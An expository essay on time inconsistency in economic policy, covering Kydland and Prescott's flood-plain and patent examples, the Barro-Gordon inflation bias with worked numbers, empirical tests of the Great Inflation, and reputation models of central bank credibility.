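# Time inconsistency in economic policy: rules, discretion and the credibility of promises, from central banks to pledges to pause AI

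## Why a policy that is best today can be wrong to carry out tomorrow

A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best plan at the time it is made but is no longer the best one to carry out later, even though the planner's goals have not changed and nothing unforeseen has happened. This usually happens because other people act on the plan before it is carried out. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) proved that the problem can trap even a well-informed government with good intentions, and their argument has since influenced the design of central banks, currency pegs and limits on government borrowing. The problem also bears on the pledges AI developers have made since 2023 to pause their work under stated conditions.

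### A town on a flood plain

In Kydland and Prescott's simplest example, society is best off if nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, dams and levees (embankments that hold a river back) are worth their cost. The government announces that it will not build any. If people believed this, nobody would live on the plain. But people can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they are up, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

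In a hypothetical town of 100 households, each would gain $30,000 from having a house on the plain instead of on higher ground. Floods would do $80,000 of damage to an unprotected house. Protection costs $50,000 per house, and the government pays for it with an equal tax on all 100 households.

Game theorists solve such a problem by backward induction, working out the last decision first and then the one before it. Here the government moves last. For each house on the plain, it can spend 50 on protection or allow 80 of damage, so it spends the 50. A household choosing a site expects this protection, so it builds on the plain to gain 30, and its house adds only 0.5 to its own tax bill (50 shared among 100 households). The other 99 reason the same way, so every household gains 30 but pays 50 in tax, a net loss of 20. If they had believed the announcement, each would have weighed the gain of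 30 against damage of 80 and stayed on the hill, and nobody would have lost anything.

In Kydland and Prescott's example, the builder considers what happens "if he and others build houses there". That reasoning fits a slightly different town, where protection means a single levee costing 5,000. One house does not justify the levee, but the government will build it for 63 or more. A household therefore wants to move to the plain only if it expects at least 62 others to do so, and the announcement might hold if every household doubts that enough others will move.

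Nobody in either town is foolish or wicked. In the first town, a government that kept its word and let the houses flood would leave each household 30 worse off than one that broke it. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the failure is "not due to myopia", since the policymaker weighs the entire future at every step. But nothing makes the later government count the effect its decision had on the earlier choices of builders who foresaw it.

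Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this can happen even when all households are identical and the government wants only their welfare. It happens only when private decisions depend on expected policy and have side effects on other people. Without the side effects, the problem goes away. If each household had to pay for its own protection, it would compare 30 with 50 and stay on the hill. Stokey also warns that interests in such a society are less aligned than they appear. Each household in this town would be happiest as the only one on the plain.

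The flood-plain government puts the same value on houses, levees and damage at both dates, and changes course only because other people have acted in the meantime. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) analyses a different case, that of a person whose tastes shift with time. Such a person discounts future pleasures at a rate that depends on how near they are, and so abandons a savings plan even though every forecast behind it came true.

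Real builders do respond to flood protection. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50 per cent compared with areas without them. The effect faded but was still detectable decades later. Those builders were responding to levees already in place, though, whereas in the flood-plain example people build because they expect levees later. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) is closer to that example. Jakarta's government has proposed a sea wall, and the paper models developers and residents who consider flood risk when they decide where to build and live. In the model, government intervention creates moral hazard (people take more risk when someone else will bear the cost), which keeps people near the coast even over the long run. Incentives to settle inland weaken the effect.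 Because these results come from a model of one city, they are better evidence of how large the effect can be than of how common it is.

Kydland and Prescott predicted that houses would go up on the floodplain "in the absence of a law prohibiting" them. Such laws may help. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports a study finding that US developers have put 844,000 housing units on floodplains since about 2000, fewer than if they had picked available parcels at random. The same was true in more than 75 per cent of the jurisdictions studied. Local limits on building would produce that pattern, although buyers' reluctance to live on floodplains would produce some of it too. A ban on houses has an advantage over a ban on levees because it takes effect before anyone has moved in, so the government can keep to it without leaving a town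 to flood.

The same problem arises with taxes and patents. Dwyer's *Rules and Discretion in Monetary Policy* considers a one-time tax on capital. Once people have saved and firms have built factories, a surprise tax can't discourage the saving and building already done, and it could pay off the government's debt and spare everyone the income taxes that service it. But people who expect the tax will save less, even if the government never imposes it. Similarly, once an invention exists, the public would gain from being free to copy it. Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would propose cancelling patents for that reason, because the effect on inventors is too obvious. They thought economists were making the same mistake about inflation, where it was harder to see.

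### Discretion, rules, commitment and credibility

A policymaker with discretion, like the flood-plain government, chooses whatever policy is best at each date and is not bound by earlier announcements. A rule is a policy that the policymaker fixes in advance, either as a constant or as a stated response to stated conditions. Commitment is an arrangement that prevents or penalizes later departures from an announced policy, such as a constitutional amendment against flood relief. Credibility is how strongly others expect the policymaker to carry out the announced policy.

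Stokey writes that "Rules imply commitment, while discretion implies its absence", and most economic models assume this. In practice, a government can publish a rule, keep full power to drop it, and find that nobody believes it. The announcement about levees was a rule of this kind, since nothing committed the government to following it.

A rule can be conditional. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, contrast a flat refusal of flood relief with a rule that limits relief to 10 per cent of a damaged property's value before the flood. The second rule lets the government respond to a flood in a way everybody knew beforehand. They also cite a 1991 US banking law that requires supervisors to act once a bank's capital (the owners' stake) falls below set thresholds and leaves them discretion above those thresholds. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, prefers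 to describe a continuum between rules and discretion. At one end, a central bank has every power and a vague instruction to promote economic well-being. At the other, it buys a fixed amount of government securities each week and decides nothing. Most proposals fall somewhere between, and even a central bank ordered to keep prices stable has to judge how much money that will take. A rule doesn't have to be permanent either. Dwyer notes that a law legislators can revise still makes policy more predictable if they seldom revise it.

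The word "consistent" causes some confusion in this literature. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the policymaker will still want to follow it when the time comes. Building levees for whoever settles on a flood plain is consistent in this sense, even though it is a bad policy. Buol and Vaughan use "time-consistent" as praise, for a policy that reaches its long-run goal.

### Inflation, unemployment and what people expect

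The argument became famous through monetary policy, where it starts from the Phillips curve, named after an economist who found in British records that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Many economists took this to mean that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, argued that it could not. Edmund Phelps had added expected inflation to the relation a year earlier, in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment Over Time*.

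Friedman imagined a central bank that wants unemployment of 3 per cent in an economy that would otherwise settle at a higher rate. The bank lets money grow faster. Spending rises, and firms' selling prices go up before wages do. Labour becomes cheaper for employers, while workers, who still have the old prices in mind, think their pay has improved. Employment rises. Then workers notice the higher prices and ask for more pay, and unemployment gradually returns to where it began, with inflation now higher. To keep unemployment at 3 per cent, the bank would have to keep surprising people with ever faster inflation. Friedman guessed that the first effects last two to five years. The process also works in reverse. When Brazil cut inflation to about 45 per cent a year, after people had come to expect more than 75 per cent, unemployment jumped because wages kept rising in line with the old expectations.

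Friedman called the level to which unemployment returns the natural rate. The name misleads a little, since he was clear that minimum wages and strong unions raise it and that better information about vacancies lowers it. What he denied was that monetary policy could hold unemployment below it for long. Kydland and Prescott put the relation into one line, here in slightly different symbols:

u = uₙ − λ(π − πᵉ)

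Unemployment is u, the natural rate is uₙ, inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The positive number λ measures how strongly unemployment responds to unexpected inflation. Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent and λ is 0.5. If people expect inflation of 2 per cent and get 4, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. If they expect 4 and get 4, unemployment is 5 per cent, so the country has higher inflation without lower unemployment.

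Much then depends on how people form πᵉ. If they extrapolate from past inflation, a central bank can keep inflation above what they expect for a while. Kydland and Prescott instead assumed rational expectations, which means that people forecast policy using what they know of the policymaker's aims and incentives. Their forecasts can be wrong, but not systematically. So when a new government cares more about unemployment than the last one did, people raise their inflation forecasts before any price has changed.

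Kydland and Prescott admitted in 1977 that the evidence for this was unsettled. One statistical test had supported it, but a study that measured firms' expectations directly had found a pattern in their errors. They replied that the study might have mismeasured expectations, and that people should stop repeating such an error once they knew of the pattern. They also held that their argument required policy to be only partly predictable, which seems right, since the households on the flood plain need only a fair idea of what the government will do. Opinion later moved their way, at least on the Phillips curve. Hall and Sargent (2017) recount in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address* that economists at first thought a rise in expected inflation shifted the curve by less than the full amount of the rise, but that the experience of the 1970s and the theory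 of rational expectations persuaded them that Friedman had been right.

### The case for rules before 1977

By then, economists had been arguing for monetary rules for decades on other grounds. Writing in Chicago after the bank failures of the Great Depression, Simons (1936) argued in *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* that legislators should set definite rules for money, because under an authority free to act as it chooses, every business venture becomes largely a speculation on what that authority will do next. His ideal was a fixed quantity of money, but he gave it up as impractical for the time being because people hoard money in some years and spend it fast in others, and banks keep inventing close substitutes for it. He settled for an instruction to hold the price level stable. Simons saw that such a rule would become partly "self-enforcing" once businesses acted on the belief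 that it would hold, which comes close to the later argument about expectations, but he did not build his case on it.

Friedman wanted a simpler rule, under which the money supply would grow at a constant rate. He proposed it to a committee of Congress in 1958, which is when the debate entered public life, according to Dellas and Tavlas in *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion*. By 1968 his figure was 3 to 5 per cent a year, though he cared less about the number than about keeping it steady and widely known. Tavlas, in *In Old Chicago*, attributes the difference between the two rules to the two men's different views of how stable long-run economic relationships are.

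Friedman favoured a rule mainly because he thought central banks know too little. A central bank reacts to today's conditions, but its action affects the economy six to fifteen months later, when conditions have changed, so it tends to do too much too late. He wrote that "we simply do not know enough" to offset small disturbances. He also distrusted the politics of monetary policy. Fischer lists the general arguments for a rule: it helps a central bank resist political pressure, gives the public a standard to judge the bank by, and makes policy certain. He accepts only the first, because a standard is of little use if it measures the wrong thing, and people want certainty about prices and jobs, not about the stock of money. Stokey is more sympathetic to the older arguments. She thinks that many of the worst policy blunders came from incompetence or interest groups, and that a rule that is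 hard to change protects a country from bad policymakers, whatever one thinks of time inconsistency.

But the older case for rules had a weakness. If steady money growth is the best policy, a central bank with discretion can choose it and remain free to do something else in an emergency, so discretion looks at least as good as any rule. Dwyer quotes an economist who was still writing in 1977 that "a judiciously chosen discretionary policy will always be superior" to a constant one. Friedman had recognized the problem, and in 1962 he compared a monetary rule to the Bill of Rights, which settles questions of free speech in advance instead of case by case. Fischer judges that, as a matter of formal logic, the weakness remained.

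Kydland and Prescott proved that discretion can lead to worse results even when officials are well informed and well meaning, as long as people can foresee what the policymaker will want to do next. The case for rules therefore doesn't have to rest on officials being too ignorant or too political to choose well, which would be as much an argument for finding better officials as for binding them. In the flood plain example, a government with discretion is free to build no levees, exactly as a rule would require, but it still ends up with a town on the plain because households chose their sites by what they expected it to do later. Dwyer traces the error to how a policymaker with discretion makes each year's choice. The policymaker treats the expectations people have already formed as fixed, and so ignores how anticipation of that choice shaped them.

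## 1977 to 1980: the proof that optimal plans are inconsistent

Kydland and Prescott explain in a footnote that they had hoped to show that optimal control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer rockets, would also work for an economy of people with rational expectations. A policymaker using this method chooses the best action at each date, given the current state of the economy and knowing that later actions will be chosen the same way. Kydland and Prescott saw early on that the method gave less than the best result for an economy, but they treated this as a minor problem until the economist Christopher Sims criticized their first analysis. The method falls short because people may change how much they save or build today if they expect policy to change tomorrow, whereas a rocket's course does not depend on expected corrections.

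### The two-period proof

Their shortest proof needs only two periods. Write g₁ and g₂ for the government's policies in the two periods, and x₁ and x₂ for what private people do in them. Everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome, and S measures it:

S = S(x₁, x₂, g₁, g₂)

People look ahead in the first period, so what they do then depends on both policies. What they do in the second period depends on both policies and on their own earlier choice:

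x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂)

Suppose the government chooses g₂ when the second period arrives. By then x₁ is history. The government adjusts g₂ until a small further change would no longer improve S, which happens when

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) = 0

Each fraction gives the effect of a small change in the lower quantity on the upper one. So the government counts the direct effect of its policy, plus the effect that comes through people's behaviour in the second period. This is the consistent policy. A government that could fix g₂ before anybody acted would solve a longer equation:

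∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) + (∂X₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

A policymaker with discretion leaves out the last term. That term is the response of first-period choices to expected second-period policy, multiplied by the value to society of a change in those choices, including any effect the change has in the second period.

At the consistent policy the other terms add up to zero, so the sign of the omitted term shows which way a commitment should move policy. For levees the sign is negative, because people who expect protection build houses on the flood plain, which makes society worse off. The later government therefore protects too much. The sign is positive for patents, where the later government gives inventors too little protection. Suppose a drug costs 30 to develop and is worth 100 to society if anyone may copy it. Under a patent the high price shuts out some patients, so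 the drug is worth only 80, of which the inventor gets 40. Once the drug exists, cancelling the patent raises its value to 100. But an inventor who expects the cancellation won't spend the 30, and society loses the net 50 the patent would have brought. Kydland and Prescott note that economists therefore ask how long patents in general should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the losses from monopoly.

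The consistent policy is also the best one if the omitted term is zero. That happens if first-period choices don't respond to expected policy, as with the rocket. It also happens if a small change in those choices would leave society neither better nor worse off, as in Stokey's case, where choices have no side effects on other people.

With more periods, a planner can work backwards from the last one. A real economy has no last period, so Kydland and Prescott looked for a consistent policy, meaning one that is the present government's best choice if everybody expects future governments to follow it. They thought ordinary practice would move towards such a policy. Officials estimate how people behave, choose the best policy for that behaviour, find that people have adjusted to the new policy, and estimate again. In most of the examples Kydland and Prescott computed, this process settled on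 the consistent policy, which gave worse results than a well-chosen rule would have. In others it never settled, and the attempts to stabilize the economy made it less stable.

### Taxing what people have already built

Stanley Fischer applied the argument to taxes in 1980, in a paper whose title refers to a "benevolent dissembling government". The UC Davis lecture notes *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency* describe three versions of his two-period economy. In one, the government can levy a lump-sum tax, which is a fixed amount per household regardless of what the household does. In another, it can tax only capital and wages, which discourages saving and work, but it can bind itself in advance. In the third, it has the same taxes but cannot bind itself, so it waits until households have saved, then sets the tax on wages to zero and takes its revenue from capital. Households foresee this when they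 decide how much to save.

Some invented numbers show the damage. Each household can spend 50 on a machine that will yield 80 next year, when the government will need 40 from each household. Raising 40 from wages costs the household 50, because the tax also discourages work. Taking 40 from a machine that already exists costs the household only the 40. If the government promises to leave machines alone and keeps its word, the household gains 30 from the machine, loses 50 through the wage tax and ends up 20 down. If households trust the promise and the government then taxes the machines, they end up only 10 down, so even a government that cares about nothing but their welfare will break it. But a household that sees this coming expects to keep at most 40 of the 80, which is less than the machine cost, and builds nothing. The government then has no machines to tax, falls back on wages, and everyone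 is 50 down. (A promise of a moderate tax on machines, low enough to leave them worth building, would do better than a full exemption.)

Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government*, notes that Fischer's problem disappears if the government uses only taxes that don't distort choices. Households then save the amount that is best for both society and themselves, and the omitted term is zero.

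The same reasoning applies to money. Calvo (1978), in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy*, assumed a government without lump-sum taxes and people who foresee everything correctly, and proved that the best monetary policy must then be inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, describe this as a result about taxation, since inflation acts as a tax on the money people hold. People hold less money when they expect prices to rise quickly, but a surprise jump in prices after they have decided how much to hold reduces the money's value without changing that decision. A government would therefore like to cause one such jump and promise stable prices from then on, and each of its successors would like to do the same. Yang (2024) restates the best plan in Calvo's model as one that gives each later period a promised inflation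 rate. A government with discretion would ignore the promised rate and make a new plan.

A government may be able to remove its successor's temptation to abandon a plan instead of forbidding the successor to do so. Persson, Persson and Svensson (2006), in *Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, prove that a government can leave its successor a particular mix of ordinary and inflation-indexed debt, with particular maturities, such that the harm from a little surprise inflation would exactly offset the gain. The successor then wants to carry out the original plan. However, only one mix works, so a treasury would need to know the economy very well to find it.

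By 1980 Kydland and Prescott had stopped looking for the single best tax policy. They wrote that it would probably be too complicated to explain to voters, that nobody could measure the tastes and technology it depended on, and that it would almost surely be inconsistent. They recommended keeping tax rates nearly constant through booms and recessions and balancing the budget on average.

### The inflation bias in numbers

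Kydland and Prescott made their argument about inflation with a diagram. Economists now usually follow a version that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, with a formula for what the central bank wants. In the example below, y is output, measured in per cent above its normal level, and π and πᵉ are again actual and expected inflation:

y = π − πᵉ

L = π² + 0.5(y − 4)²

L is the loss the bank tries to keep small. The bank dislikes inflation and would like output to be 4 per cent above normal. That wish can be reasonable. Blinder (2006) observes in *Monetary Policy Today* that output tends to be too low where firms have some monopoly power, so raising it should bring gains.

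The bank chooses inflation after people have fixed their wages, so it takes πᵉ as given. The loss is smallest where its derivative, 2π + (π − πᵉ − 4), equals zero, which gives

π = (πᵉ + 4) / 3

If people expect no inflation, the bank creates 1.33 per cent. But people who know what the bank wants will not expect zero. If they expected 1.33, it would choose 1.78, and if they expected 1.78, it would choose 1.93. The bank does what people expect only when they expect 2 per cent. At that rate, the harm from a little more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output.

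| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank creates | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 + 3.56 = 5.33 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 + 18 = 18 |

Discretion leads to a loss of 12. If the bank promises zero inflation, people believe it and the bank keeps its word, the loss is 8 and output is the same. The inflation bias therefore adds 4 to the loss without raising output. Breaking a promise that people believe would cut the bank's loss to 5.33, which is why people would not believe it. No promise can remove the remaining 8, which comes from wanting more output than monetary policy can sustain.

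The bias equals the weight on output times the amount by which the bank wants to exceed normal output, here 0.5 × 4. A bank that aimed for normal output would have no bias. In the table's last row, the bank stops inflating while people still expect 2 per cent inflation. This causes a recession and a loss of 18, so a bank stuck at 2 per cent has good reason to stay there even though it would prefer zero.

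### Ireland's test

The Nobel committee, in a summary that UC Davis reprints, credits the 1977 paper with explaining the failure to fight inflation in the 1970s. This historical claim is harder to establish than the theorem.

Ireland (1998, journal version 1999), in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation*, tested this explanation on US figures from 1960 to mid-1997. In his model, the central bank aims for unemployment at a fixed fraction of the natural rate. If the fraction is 0.8, a rise in the natural rate from 5 to 7.5 per cent raises the bank's target from 4 to 6 per cent. The gap between the natural rate and the target widens from 1 point to 1.5, and the inflation bias grows by half. Inflation should therefore rise and fall with the natural rate over the long run.

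Ireland found that it did. Inflation and unemployment drifted together over the decades, and his tests rejected, at the 5 per cent level or better, the possibility that they were unconnected. The theory fitted the quarter-to-quarter movements badly. It placed ten restrictions on them, and the test statistic was 274.9, when anything above 29.6 would have been enough to reject the restrictions at the 0.1 per cent level. The main problem was that when inflation departed from the level the theory implied, it stayed away for a long time. Ireland replied that nobody should expect three simple equations to capture every quarterly movement, which is fair. But the case then rests on the long-run match, and because US inflation made only one great rise and one great fall in those years, any other cause with the same timing would match too.

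Nonejad, in *Reproducing the results in "Does the time-consistency problem explain the behavior*", reproduced Ireland's central results with a different statistical method, so they don't depend on Ireland's choice of technique. Inflation in many rich countries was low in the 1960s, peaked in the 1970s or early 1980s and then fell. *Testing Commitment Models of Monetary Policy* applied Ireland's model to these countries and found that it fitted only the United States. Since the other countries had similar inflation histories, the model's fit to the United States probably reflects something incidental, though time inconsistency could still have operated elsewhere through a different channel.

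### Did central bankers want unemployment below the natural rate?

Alan Blinder, an economist and former board member of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised a simpler objection in his 1997 *Distinguished Lecture on Economics in Government*. He argued that central bankers who understand that they cannot hold unemployment below the natural rate will not try to. In a 1994 interview on Wrightson's *Alan Blinder* page, while still at the Fed, he had described the goal as getting unemployment to about the natural rate without overshooting. In the numerical example, such a bank replaces the 4 with a zero, and the inflation bias disappears. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* similarly argues that a central bank can respond to recessions without letting average inflation rise, so it can avoid the bad outcome without a binding commitment. By 2006 Blinder considered the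 whole debate over, though he allowed that others might disagree.

Chappell and McGregor (2003), in *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?*, report a reply by Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini. In the theory, a central bank in the bad equilibrium keeps inflation going because stopping would cause a recession, as in the last row of the table, and not because it wants to surprise anyone. So it proves little that the Fed's records show no plot to fool workers. This answers those who searched the records for such plots, but it doesn't answer Blinder's main point, because the bias still arises only if the bank wants output above normal.

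Chappell and McGregor therefore read the detailed records of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns chaired the Fed. They found considerable pressure for low unemployment. In 1974 one governor warned that Congress might not accept even 5 per cent unemployment and would certainly not accept 6. In 1975 the president of the Boston Fed said that growth of 5 per cent over the coming year was too slow to defend to Congress or the public. In 1977 a staff economist explained that changes in the workforce had raised the unemployment rate consistent with an economy at capacity. Governor Charles Partee concluded that 6¼ per cent might be a pretty good rate, but said he had heard nothing in Washington to suggest that anyone there would accept it.

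The records also show that the committee took expected inflation as given and decided policy one meeting at a time. In 1978 Partee spoke of inflation already built into labour contracts. In 1976 the Boston president complained that the staff's forecasts stopped too soon to show the inflation that easier money would cause. Burns agreed that long-run aims were beneficial but said the committee had a specific decision to make that day. The president of the St. Louis Fed compared the committee to an alcoholic who takes a little drink each time and always means to reform later.

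This is good evidence that the theory's ingredients were present, but weaker evidence that they caused the inflation. Chappell and McGregor acknowledge that their method cannot test one explanation against another and that they had to select what to report. They attribute part of the worsening of inflation in the 1970s to a rise in the natural rate, which the estimates they cite from the time put at 4.7 per cent in the mid-1960s and 5.4 per cent in the mid-1970s. In their model inflation is proportional to the natural rate, so that rise would have raised inflation from 2 per cent to only 2.3, whereas US inflation passed 10 per cent in 1974. Most of the increase must then have come from elsewhere in the model, and they suggest that Richard Nixon, who blamed a weak economy for his election defeat in 1960, pushed the Fed to worry less about inflation. That may well be right, but as they concede,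 a change in preferences is hard to refute because nobody observes preferences directly.

### Or did they misread the economy?

The main rival explanation is that policymakers made honest mistakes about how the economy worked. Romer and Romer (2002), in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, attribute the large changes in US policy over fifty years mostly to changes in policymakers' beliefs. Romer and Romer (2024) find that policymakers in 1978 thought monetary policy could not reduce inflation on its own and insisted that growth slow only mildly.

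Primiceri, in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, models policymakers who set the best policy they can given their beliefs, and who revise those beliefs as new data arrive. Inflation in the model is usually low, but it rises when policymakers underestimate both the natural rate of unemployment, which leads them to see more slack in the labour market than there is, and how long inflation persists. The estimated model closely matches policymakers' beliefs, their policies, and US inflation and unemployment.

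Chappell and McGregor have two answers. The committee knew that its decisions risked keeping inflation going, and if the trouble was a mistake, years of high inflation should have revealed it. The second answer seems weaker on reflection, because a committee that believed monetary policy couldn't bring inflation down would not have read continuing inflation as a sign of its own error. Chappell and McGregor deal better with Blinder's 1994 claim that oil and food prices were to blame. They quote Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, who argued in 2003 that higher oil prices would have added little to US inflation if the Fed had not accommodated them. In August 1975 a senior Fed staff member did propose letting money grow faster because food and energy prices had risen.

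The two explanations are harder to tell apart than the debate between their supporters suggests. In *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, Sargent, Williams and Zha assume that the economy works as Kydland and Prescott described, but that the government uses a Phillips curve that leaves out expected inflation. They point out that even endless data need not expose this mistake, and that it need not change the outcome. A government that overlooks expectations can reach the same inflation rate as one that understands them but can't commit, because both treat expected inflation as beyond their control. Doyle and Lam, in *Is the New Keynesian Explanation of the Great Dis-Inflation Consistent*, add that all the main theories broadly fit the US figures, so economists often argue over which is more plausible.

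Which explanation is right affects whether high inflation is likely to return. If ignorance caused it, the risk is lower now because economists have since learned better. But in Ireland's model, bad luck pushed up the natural rate and inflation with it, and good luck later brought both down. He therefore concluded that bad luck would eventually bring high inflation back unless the Fed received a mandate that committed it more firmly to low inflation.

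King and Lu, in *The Rise, Fall, and Stabilization of US Inflation*, use a different kind of evidence, the inflation forecasts that professional forecasters made at the time. In their model, the public doesn't know whether the policymaker can commit and learns from what happens. The forecasts point to policy without commitment before 1980 and with commitment afterwards. This supports the time-inconsistency account, but fitting the forecasts doesn't show that an explanation based on mistaken beliefs would fit them worse.

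### Temptations that survive Blinder's objection

A central bank may be tempted to inflate even if it aims only for the natural rate of unemployment. Alex Cukierman showed that this can happen when the bank minds recessions more than booms and cannot predict which is coming. Blinder doubts that low unemployment is harmful in itself, and asks whether Americans lost anything when their rate fell to 3.9 per cent in the late 1990s. Suppose a bank shares that view. It aims for normal output, puts a weight of 0.5 on the square of any shortfall, and ignores any excess. Output is equally likely to turn out 3 per cent above or below normal, and the bank must act before it knows which. Surprise inflation would soften a recession, and the bank would not mind the extra output in a boom, so it is inclined to create some. People expect this, and inflation settles at 0.75 per cent with output no higher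 on average. Blinder accepts that this may be the best reason for a central bank to treat low unemployment as harmful.

Sun (2026), in *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy*, finds that the distribution of wealth gives central banks another reason to create surprise inflation. Such inflation shrinks the real value of debts, so it moves wealth from cautious lenders to people who have borrowed to buy shares and other risky assets. These borrowers put more of each extra dollar into risky investments than the lenders do, so the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk falls and firms invest more. A central bank with discretion would like to do this every year. Borrowers foresee it and borrow less, or demand a higher return for taking risks, and the economy ends up with more inflation, more expensive capital and less investment than under commitment.

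In Sun's model, the extra inflation is proportional to how widely people differ in their willingness to put new wealth at risk. It remains even if the government's debts stay fixed, which sets it apart from the temptation that Persson and colleagues proposed to remove. If a regulator could freely tax or subsidize risky investment, the central bank would have no reason to use inflation for this purpose. Using US household surveys since 1989, Sun also shows that share prices respond more strongly to monetary policy when the distribution of wealth and debt makes the effect large. This is evidence that the channel exists, but not that any central bank has raised inflation to exploit it.

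## 1983 to 1990: can reputation take the place of a binding rule?

In the one-period model, a central bank gains by breaking a promise of zero inflation that the public believed, because there is no later period in which it could lose from doing so. A real central bank faces the same public again the next year. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether the prospect of losing the public's trust could make a bank keep its promise without a law requiring it to. They concluded that it could to some extent, and economists spent the rest of the decade arguing about how much.

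### What a broken promise gains and costs

In the numerical example, a central bank that people trust has a loss of 8 if it keeps its promise of zero inflation and 5.33 if it breaks it. Suppose that after a broken promise people distrust the bank for one year, then believe it again. During that year they expect the discretionary 2 per cent inflation and get it, and the bank's loss is 12 instead of 8. Breaking the promise therefore lowers the bank's loss by 2.67 now and raises it by 4 a year later.

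Write δ for the discount factor, the weight the bank gives today to a loss one year away. The bank keeps its word if

4δ ≥ 2.67

which requires a δ of at least 0.67. If people never trust the bank again, it pays the 4 every year, and the condition becomes

4(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.67

which holds for any δ of 0.4 or more.

Whether a bank meets both conditions depends partly on the length of a period in the model, which is the time the bank can benefit from a surprise before people adjust. Friedman guessed that this adjustment takes two to five years. If a period were one year, a bank that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would have a δ of 0.95 and would easily meet both conditions. If a period is five years, a government that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a δ of only 0.62, and it will break its promise if distrust lasts for just one period.

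An impatient bank can still make a believable promise if the promise is more modest. With a δ of 0.5 and one period of distrust, nobody would believe a promise of zero inflation, but people could believe a promise of 0.29 per cent. Breaking that promise would gain the bank 1.96. The distrust would then cause a loss of 3.92 in the next period, which the bank discounts by half to 1.96, the same as the gain. A slightly higher target is easier to believe because it reduces the gain from cheating faster than it reduces the loss from distrust.

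Barro and Gordon themselves used a different formula. In the example's terms, it is

L = π² − 4y + 8

which drops the part of the earlier formula that made each extra point of output worth less than the one before. Discretion still leads to 2 per cent inflation and a loss of 12. But a surprise is now more attractive, so breaking a promise of zero gains the bank 4, exactly what a year of distrust costs. Because the cost comes later, it always counts for less than the gain, and with one year of distrust no bank can make people believe in zero inflation. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is

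π = 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

or 0.11 per cent when δ is 0.9 and 0.67 per cent when δ is 0.5. Barro and Gordon therefore described the result of reputation as an average of discretion and the ideal rule. Fischer, who used a formula of the same form as the numerical example, found that a patient government could keep inflation at zero. So whether reputation can do the whole job of a rule depends partly on how quickly extra output loses its appeal, which nobody has measured well.

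### Emergencies

Barro and Gordon used their model to explain why inflation rises in wars. A government at war cares more about the present, so the prospect of losing public trust later deters it less. It also needs money urgently, and surprise inflation reduces the real value of its debts. They calculated that, with about $1 trillion of US public debt outstanding in 1981, each 1 per cent of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly as much as it earned in a year from creating money.

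If the value of surprise inflation varies, the best rule no longer sets the same inflation rate every year. For example, if the 4 in the formula above becomes a 6 in emergencies and a 2 in calm years, and the two are equally common, the best rule sets inflation at 1 per cent in emergencies and lets prices fall by 1 per cent a year in calm years. People expect zero inflation on average, so the emergency inflation surprises them and does some good. The falling prices cause a small recession, and stable prices would be better for everyone that year. But if the bank always kept prices stable in calm years, people would expect inflation of 0.5 per cent, and the surprise in an emergency would be smaller. Barro and Gordon describe the bank as investing in credibility when doing so causes less harm and using it when it matters most.

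Governments have sometimes behaved much like this. Fischer pointed out that after the Napoleonic Wars, the American Civil War and the First World War, Britain and the United States pushed prices down to return their currencies to their old value in gold. He thought the theory of time inconsistency ought to explain why countries could resist the temptation to inflate until then, and why some resisted it better than others afterwards.

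### How does the public agree on a punishment?

The model has too many solutions. If δ is 0.9 in the numerical example, the bank will deliver any inflation rate from zero to 2 per cent that people expect. The period of distrust can have any length except zero. Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to choose among these possibilities. Permanent distrust seems best in theory because it deters cheating most and, in a model where the bank never cheats, it never occurs.

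Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, added another possibility. After a broken promise, people might expect inflation even higher than the discretionary 2 per cent. The bank would prefer less inflation, but would deliver that higher rate for a year if that were the only way to regain their trust. Such a threat can support lower inflation than ordinary distrust can. Rogoff didn't find the threat plausible, but included it to show how little the theory ruled out.

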